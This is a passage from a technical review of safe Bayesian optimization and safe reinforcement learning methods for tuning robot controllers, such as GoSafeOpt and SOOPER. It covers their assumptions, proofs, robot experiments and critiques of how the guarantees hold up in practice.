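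2. **Smoothness.** The reward and the constraints have an RKHS norm of at most B, and the engineer knows their Lipschitz constants. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, argue that engineers cannot at present derive B from what they usually know about a machine.
3. **Well-behaved noise.** The errors in the measured rewards and constraint values are independent of one another, and large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution, or rarer.
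4. **Bounded movement.** The computer measures the state at fixed intervals, and the engineer knows a limit Ξ on how far any action can move it in between.
5. **Constraints on the worst moment.** Each constraint concerns the lowest value that some function of the state reaches during a run, such as the smallest distance to an obstacle.

The fifth assumption excludes limits on a total, such as the energy a robot uses per run. Suppose the limit is 10 units, and the robot has used 6 under a new policy when the computer switches to a backup that needs another 7. Each part is within the limit, but the total is 13. SOOPER, the method of Wendl and colleagues, can handle such limits. At each step, it adds the amount used so far to a pessimistic forecast of how much more the robot will use if it takes the proposed action and then follows a cautious fallback policy. If the sum reaches the limit, the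 robot switches to the fallback. SOOPER has to learn a model of how the robot moves to make this forecast, whereas GoSafeOpt doesn't need one.

Sukhija and colleagues also assume that the starting state x₀ is fixed and known, that the number of candidate policies is finite, and that the robot behaves the same way each time it runs a given policy from a given state.

### Why all the trials are safe

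Under these assumptions, Sukhija and colleagues prove that all of GoSafeOpt's trials are safe with probability at least 1 − δ, where the user chooses δ. Chance enters only through the confidence intervals. Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, set their width with

$$\sqrt{\beta_n} = B + 4\sigma\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta) + \Gamma_n + 1} .$$

B is the RKHS norm bound, σ describes the size of the noise, and Γₙ is the most information the measurements from the first n − 1 trials could provide about the reward and the constraints. With this choice, the probability that the intervals contain the true values for all policies, functions and trials simultaneously is at least 1 − δ. If δ is 0.05, there is at most a 5% chance that any interval misses a true value during the search, however many trials it takes.

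The rest of the proof assumes that the intervals are correct and involves no further probability. Local exploration is safe for the same reason as SafeOpt. For global exploration, the main step is a chain of inequalities for a stored pair (a_s, x_s) and any state x:

$$g_i(a_s,x) \ \ge\ g_i(a_s,x_s) - L_x\|x-x_s\| \ \ge\ g_i(a_s,x_0) - L_x\|x-x_s\| \ \ge\ l_n(a_s,i) - L_x\|x-x_s\| .$$

The first inequality follows from the Lipschitz constant, the second from the Markov argument, and the third from the confidence interval. If the boundary condition holds at x, the last expression is at least L_xΞ, so the backup would have a margin of at least L_xΞ if it started at x.

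Until the next measurement, the state moves by at most Ξ, which can reduce this margin by at most L_xΞ. The backup would therefore keep the robot safe from every state on the way. Each of those states must itself be safe, because it would be the first state of a safe run. The robot therefore stays safe until it switches to a backup. It also stays safe after the switch, because at the measurement where the condition fails, at least one backup still has a margin of zero or more, and the computer picks the best one.

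If the condition never fails, the same reasoning shows that the whole run is safe, so the new policy is safe from x₀. GoSafeOpt can then add the policy to the safe set and store the states it visited as backups. The safe set and the backups remain valid, so the same argument applies to the next trial.

Baumann and colleagues prove the same kind of guarantee for GoSafe. A robot that moves continuously can't leave the safe set without first reaching its border, and every state on the border has a backup with enough margin to make up for the coarseness of the grid.

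### What "globally optimal" means

Safety doesn't depend on whether the search finds anything. In their second theorem, Sukhija and colleagues prove that if the best safe policy, a\*, is "discoverable" at some point in the search, then after a finite number of trials GoSafeOpt recommends a policy whose reward is within ε of that of a\*, again with probability at least 1 − δ.

A policy is discoverable if SafeOpt's step-by-step expansion could reach it from policies already in the safe set. SafeOpt alone can only find policies that are discoverable at the outset, whereas GoSafeOpt can make a policy discoverable later, when global exploration adds a policy from another safe region. Sukhija and colleagues give a sufficient condition for this: some policy outside the safe set keeps to states that the backups already cover, and local exploration can reach the best policy, a\*, from there. a\* itself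 may leave the covered states, as long as a more cautious policy in the same region stays within them.

GoSafeOpt provably tries every candidate policy eventually, because there are finitely many and it doesn't repeat an interrupted one until new backups justify another attempt. The proof gives no useful limit on how long the search takes.

Sukhija and colleagues expect the condition to hold in many practical cases because good policies tend to pass through similar states to other safe policies, but this is an observation about typical tasks, not part of the theorem. Baumann and colleagues warn that the best policy may take a robot outside the known safe area on its way to the goal, and GoSafe would then interrupt that policy. The problem extends beyond these two algorithms. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the set of policies a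 learner knows to be feasible may not grow enough to include the best one.

GoSafeOpt can miss the best policy. For example, a fixed-wing drone, which can't stop in mid-air, might need to fly from a launch site to a landing strip, with a circular no-fly zone of 1 km radius halfway along the direct line between them. The policy's one parameter sets how far to the left or right of the zone's centre the drone passes. A second restricted area begins 3 km to the left, while the right is open and has better winds, so the best route is on the right. However, the only safe route the engineer knows is on the left.

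Local exploration finds the left-hand routes, all of which stay on the direct line or to the left of it. The largest safety margin on that side is 1 km, for a drone that passes midway between the two restricted areas. With L_x = 1 and Ξ = 0.1 km, each stored state therefore covers at most 0.9 km. But a drone that passes the zone on the right must be at least 1 km to the right of the line when it is level with the zone's centre, so it is at least 1 km from every stored state. Differences in heading or speed would only add to this distance. GoSafeOpt will therefore interrupt every right-hand flight, although many are safe. Retrying doesn't help, since more flights on the left never produce backups on the right. The search ends with the best left-hand route, which doesn't contradict the theorem because the best policy was never discoverable.

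An engineer who knew about the right-hand side could add a safe route there to the starting policies. GoSafe might find one on its own if it could start trials anywhere. The drone can go either way once it is past the no-fly zone, so the search over starting states could cross to the right at that point and work back towards the launch site. With a real drone, those trials would have to start in mid-air. Sukhija and colleagues suggest combining GoSafeOpt's stored backups with an active search over states, but leave this to future work.

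## What did the robot tests show, and do the guarantees hold in practice?

### GoSafe on a pendulum

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm that rotates horizontally. The controller has to keep the pole upright by moving only the arm. The pendulum is fast and unstable, so a backup has little time to act.

GoSafe tuned two gains, each between 0 and 1, which set how strongly the motor reacts to the angle of the pole and to the angle of the arm. A trial was safe if both angles stayed within 90 degrees of zero. GoSafe first ran 20 ordinary SafeOpt trials in one safe region, then 100 trials from other starting states to build up backups. In the global search that followed, the computer had to interrupt most of the trials. The pole never fell in any run. GoSafe eventually found a second safe region, separate from the first, whose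 best controller was slightly better, but this took more than 100 trials beyond the initial 20.

For comparison, the researchers ran expected improvement with constraints (EIC), a form of Bayesian optimization that avoids settings likely to fail but accepts some failures. EIC found about equally good controllers after only 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and 18 trials with 7 failures in another. The trial counts are not quite comparable, because EIC used a length scale ten times longer than GoSafe's. A longer length scale amounts to assuming that results change more slowly as the gains change, so each trial gives information about a wider range of gains.

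The test also involved some shortcuts. The first two stages ended after a set number of trials, every global trial began from the usual starting state, and β, which sets the width of the confidence intervals, stayed at 3. The computer measured the state 50 times a second, while 1,000 is typical in robotics. It switched to the backup when the pessimistic safety margin fell below 1 radian, out of a possible 1.57.

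### GoSafeOpt on a robot arm

Sukhija and colleagues tested GoSafeOpt on a seven-joint robot arm, the Franka Emika Panda, first in simulation and then in the laboratory. The state had too many dimensions for GoSafe, so they compared GoSafeOpt with SafeOpt. For tasks with more than two parameters, they used SafeOptSwarm, a version of SafeOpt that works better in larger parameter spaces.

| Task | State variables | Tuned parameters | Runs × trials | Safe trials, GoSafeOpt | Safe trials, SafeOpt or SafeOptSwarm |
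|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a point (simulated) | 6 | 2 | 20 × 200 | 99.9% | 100% |
| Following a path (simulated) | 7 | 4 | 20 × 200 | 100% | 100% |
| Following a path beside a wall (real) | 6 | 3 | 3 × 50 | 100% | 100% |

In the reaching task, the parameters set the balance between accuracy and effort. Because nothing could break in the simulator, the researchers could try a grid of settings, and they found a separate safe region with better controllers. SafeOpt never reached that region and hardly improved on its starting policy, which was already close to the best in its own region. GoSafeOpt found the other region and ended within 0.007 of the best reward on the grid, well inside its tolerance of 0.1.

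A safety rate of 99.9% means that roughly four of the 4,000 trials failed. All the failures happened during local exploration, which follows SafeOpt's rule, and Sukhija and colleagues say that SafeOpt might well have failed in the same way if it had started in the other region. The backups therefore worked, and the problem was the statistical model or its settings. Wider confidence intervals would have prevented the failures but slowed the search.

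The path-following task rewarded fast movement as long as the arm stayed within a fixed distance of the path. GoSafeOpt did considerably better than SafeOptSwarm. EIC matched GoSafeOpt's performance but averaged more than 15 unsafe trials per run.

The real arm had to follow a path close to a wall. Each of the three parameters scaled the manufacturer's stiffness setting in one direction, from 0 to 1.2 times the original, and the search started at 0.6. During global exploration the arm sometimes headed for the wall, and the backup policy steered it away. GoSafeOpt recommended 1.2 in two of the three directions. With these settings, the arm was stiffer than under the manufacturer's controller and tracked the path better. Since 1.2 was the highest value allowed, a stiffer setting might have been better.

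GoSafeOpt also beat SafeOptSwarm on the real arm, but Sukhija and colleagues could not show that this task has separate safe regions. The advantage may have come from speed, because a global jump can reach settings within 50 trials that step-by-step expansion would certify only much later, even within a single safe region. The perfect safety record covers only 150 trials, so it does not rule out a small chance of failure. If each trial had an independent 2% chance of failing, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no failures.

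How much local exploration to do before a global search is a matter of judgment. Sukhija and colleagues studied this in a simulated system with one parameter and two separate safe regions. They started GoSafeOpt in the worse region and gave it 20 trials. GoSafeOpt found good settings sooner with five local trials before each global search than with ten. With only one local trial and up to ten global ones, it had too few backups and got stuck at a bad setting, although every trial was safe.

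### The tested version and the proved one

The version of GoSafeOpt that ran on the arm differs from the one in the proofs in several ways:

- **Fixed stages.** Local exploration stopped after a set number of trials, for example 20 on the real arm, instead of continuing until it had nothing left to learn.
- **Hand-set distances.** Instead of calculating how far the robot may stray from a stored state, the tested version sorted stored states into two groups, those with a large safety margin and those with a smaller one, and gave each group a fixed permitted distance. The researchers chose these distances by how strongly the kernel correlates two states, with cut-offs of 0.90 and 0.94.
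- **A subsample of stored states.** The model became slow as data accumulated. Once it held more than 1,000 points, the program kept a random 500, favoring those with small safety margins.
- **Fixed confidence intervals.** The intervals extended three or four standard deviations either side of the prediction, whatever width the theorem would have required.

Sukhija and colleagues write that their practical changes give up the optimality guarantee but keep the safety guarantee. They do not list the fixed intervals among these changes. Discarding stored states is harmless for the boundary check, since having fewer backups only makes the computer switch earlier. The hand-set distances are safe only if they are at least as strict as the ones the theorem would give, and checking this requires the Lipschitz constant. The fixed intervals are a bigger problem because nobody derived them from a failure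 probability, so there is no promised failure rate to compare with the four failures in simulation.

The researchers agree that the assumptions are crucial for the theory and hard to verify in practice, but say that engineers have still used safe Bayesian optimization successfully in many applications. They say the gap between theory and practice needs more research. For their own robot arm, they used the simulator to find a sensible range for the kernel settings, β and the permitted distances, then fine-tuned most of them with cautious experiments on the hardware. This is a reasonable way to set up a robot, but it makes safety depend on the simulator and the engineer's care as well as on the theorem.

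### A four-legged robot

*Tuning Legged Locomotion Controllers via Safe Bayesian Optimization* (Widmer, Kang and colleagues, 2023) applied GoSafeOpt to a harder test case, the Unitree Go1, a walking robot with twelve motors. Its controller plans each movement with a model of the robot's body, but the model represents the motors and joint friction poorly. Feedback gains, which engineers usually tune by hand, correct the resulting errors. Motors in the same position on each leg shared gains, leaving six to tune. The state had 24 dimensions, an angle and a speed for each motor.

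The best gains depend on the gait, so the researchers extended GoSafeOpt to treat the gait as a context, an extra input that the user sets and the search does not change. Five numbers describe a gait: how long a stride takes, what share of it a foot spends on the ground, and the timing of three legs relative to the first. The statistical model covers gains and gaits together, so data from one gait can help tune the next. The safety and optimality proofs still apply as long as the engineer knows safe starting gains for every gait.

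In simulation, the researchers tuned a trot and then a crawl, ten times. A trial was unsafe if the joint angles strayed too far from the planned ones. GP-UCB, which ignores safety, broke this limit in 4.7% of trials for the trot and 8% for the crawl. GoSafeOpt and SafeOpt never did, and GoSafeOpt performed nearly as well as GP-UCB on the trot. On the real robot, GoSafeOpt tuned each gait in 50 trials, in three separate runs, without a violation. The tuned gains greatly reduced the tracking error. The best gains for the trot did noticeably worse on the crawl than gains tuned for the crawl.

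This study also used fixed confidence intervals and replaced the boundary condition with a rule based on hand-picked probabilities. Widmer and colleagues say that engineers generally don't know the Lipschitz constant beforehand, so they often choose overly cautious settings. A wrong setting for the backup rule can make global exploration unsafe or prevent it altogether.

### Can an engineer know the RKHS norm?

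Fiedler and colleagues, including Trimpe, who also co-wrote GoSafe and GoSafeOpt, challenged SafeOpt and the methods built on it on these grounds. They say that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the theoretically valid β with a constant, often 2, and so lost its guarantee. In their numerical experiments, the true function went significantly outside the confidence intervals computed with these constants, even under fairly easy conditions.

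Newer formulas can fix this part of the problem. They give valid intervals that are only slightly wider than those from the usual rules of thumb, and SafeOpt performed well and stayed safe with them. But the formulas need B, the RKHS norm bound, which engineers currently have no way to work out. If B is too small, the intervals are too narrow, and in the experiments this led to significant safety violations. Fiedler and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently ensure that these algorithms are safe in practice as long as their safety depends on B.

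The objection also applies to GoSafeOpt's backups, because the boundary condition relies on the same intervals.

Their remedy, Lipschitz-only Safe Bayesian Optimization (LoSBO), takes the Gaussian process out of the safety decision. It needs a Lipschitz constant L and a limit E on the size of any measurement error. If a trial at a gives the result y, the true value is at least y − E. A new input a′ is therefore safe if

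$$y - E - L\,\|a-a'\| \ \ge\ h ,$$

where h is the safety threshold. With y = 0.5, E = 0.1, L = 2 and h = 0, the trial certifies everything within a distance of 0.2. The Gaussian process only decides which of the certified inputs to try next. If it is wrong, the search wastes trials but stays safe, so engineers can set β however they like.

LoSBO still requires L and E to be correct. Fiedler and colleagues argue that control engineers are used to such quantities and can derive a Lipschitz constant from physics or a detailed simulation, but they leave it to practitioners to judge each case. Experience with the walking robot suggests this will not always be easy. A strict limit on measurement error also rules out normally distributed noise, which has no maximum. Even so, an engineer can reason about L and E, but not about B. The evidence for LoSBO comes from synthetic functions, on which it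 compared very favorably with other SafeOpt-type methods. It has no backup policies, so it cannot cross a gap, although its lower bound could in principle replace the one in GoSafeOpt's boundary condition.

### When the noise is not well behaved

GoSafeOpt also assumes that large measurement errors are rare and that errors are equally likely at every setting. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) lists cases where these assumptions fail, including network delays, radar and lidar readings, and robots whose measurements are noisier under some settings than others. Baumann also co-authored GoSafe and GoSafeOpt.

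Their method needs a noise distribution from which a computer can draw samples. Before each trial, it draws a number of imaginary errors and takes the largest as the bound on the real one. A formula gives the number of samples needed for a bound that the real error exceeds with probability at most ν. The user also chooses κ, the accepted chance that the samples were misleading. In the case of a single unknown function, trial t needs the smallest m for which

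$$(1-\nu)^m \le \frac{6\kappa}{\pi^2 t^2} .$$

The right-hand side shrinks with t so that the chances of being misled total at most κ over the whole search. The experiments used ν = 0.1 and κ = 0.001, which require 71 samples for the first trial and 171 for the two-hundredth. This takes very little computation, but ν = 0.1 also means that the stated safety guarantee holds with a probability of only 90%.

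In a synthetic example with frequent large errors that grew with the input, standard intervals led to unsafe trials, while the new ones did not. Tokmak and colleagues also tuned a simulated Franka arm on a task modelled on GoSafeOpt's reaching task. None of the 200 trials was unsafe, although the noise in this test was modelled as normally distributed. They criticise fixing β, as GoSafeOpt and others do, because it leaves the guarantees without practical value. Their own intervals still depend on a known RKHS norm. They built the synthetic functions to have a norm of 1, but used the same value for the arm without deriving it, so the objection of Fiedler and colleagues remains unanswered.

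### Backup policies for neural networks

Wendl and colleagues, who include Krause, also criticize safe Bayesian optimization because it typically ignores the step-by-step structure of a control problem and handles only a few parameters. The criticism about structure does not fit GoSafeOpt, whose backups depend on it. The one about parameters does, since the arm experiments tuned between two and four and the walking robot had six, while a neural network policy has thousands or more.

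SOOPER, their method, can train such policies. It starts from a cautious fallback policy, which may come from a simulator or from recorded data, and repeats three steps:

1. **Run with a fallback.** The robot switches to the fallback unless its costs so far and its forecast costs together stay below the safety budget d:

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t\, Q(s_t,a_t) < d .$$

Here c is the cost up to time t, Q is the forecast, and γ, slightly below 1, gives later costs less weight. SOOPER makes the forecast pessimistic by adding a penalty wherever its model of the robot is uncertain.

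2. **Update the model.** The new data improve the model, which in practice is a group of neural networks. SOOPER measures uncertainty by how much their predictions disagree.

3. **Train in the model.** The next policy practices in simulated runs. A run ends wherever the fallback would have taken over, and the policy receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward that the fallback would have earned from there. It therefore pays to avoid the fallback only when the policy can do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration.

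Like SAILR, which Wagener and colleagues introduced in 2021, SOOPER ends a run at the point of intervention. In SAILR the user sets the final reward, whereas SOOPER calculates it from the fallback. Wendl and colleagues also say that SAILR's performance guarantee requires interventions to die out over time but includes no conditions that ensure they do.

For SOOPER they prove that, with high probability, every episode stays within the safety budget. They also prove a limit on the regret, the total reward lost over N episodes compared with always using the best safe policy. It grows no faster than

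$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N},$$

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the robot's dynamics. If Γ grows slowly enough, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. GoSafeOpt's theorem, by comparison, concerns only the policy recommended at the end.

The proofs need a fallback that is safe under every model consistent with the initial data. They also need known Lipschitz constants and a known RKHS norm bound for the robot's dynamics, so the problem that Fiedler and colleagues raised applies here too. The safety budget limits the expected cost per episode, so a budget above zero allows some harm.

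SOOPER's experiments are broader than GoSafeOpt's. On five simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues trained fallback policies under slightly wrong physics, then continued training under the correct physics. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and on each it performed at least as well as every competing method that also stayed within the budget. The methods compared included SAILR. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when swinging up a pole using only 64×64-pixel grayscale images, and when its fallback policy was learned from two million recorded steps of a navigation task.

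Finally, they trained a remote-controlled race car directly on the track. The car had to reach a goal behind three tires without hitting them. Its controller acted 60 times a second, despite delays in the motors and position measurements. In five separate runs, SOOPER stayed within the safety limit throughout training and ended with about twice the fallback's reward.
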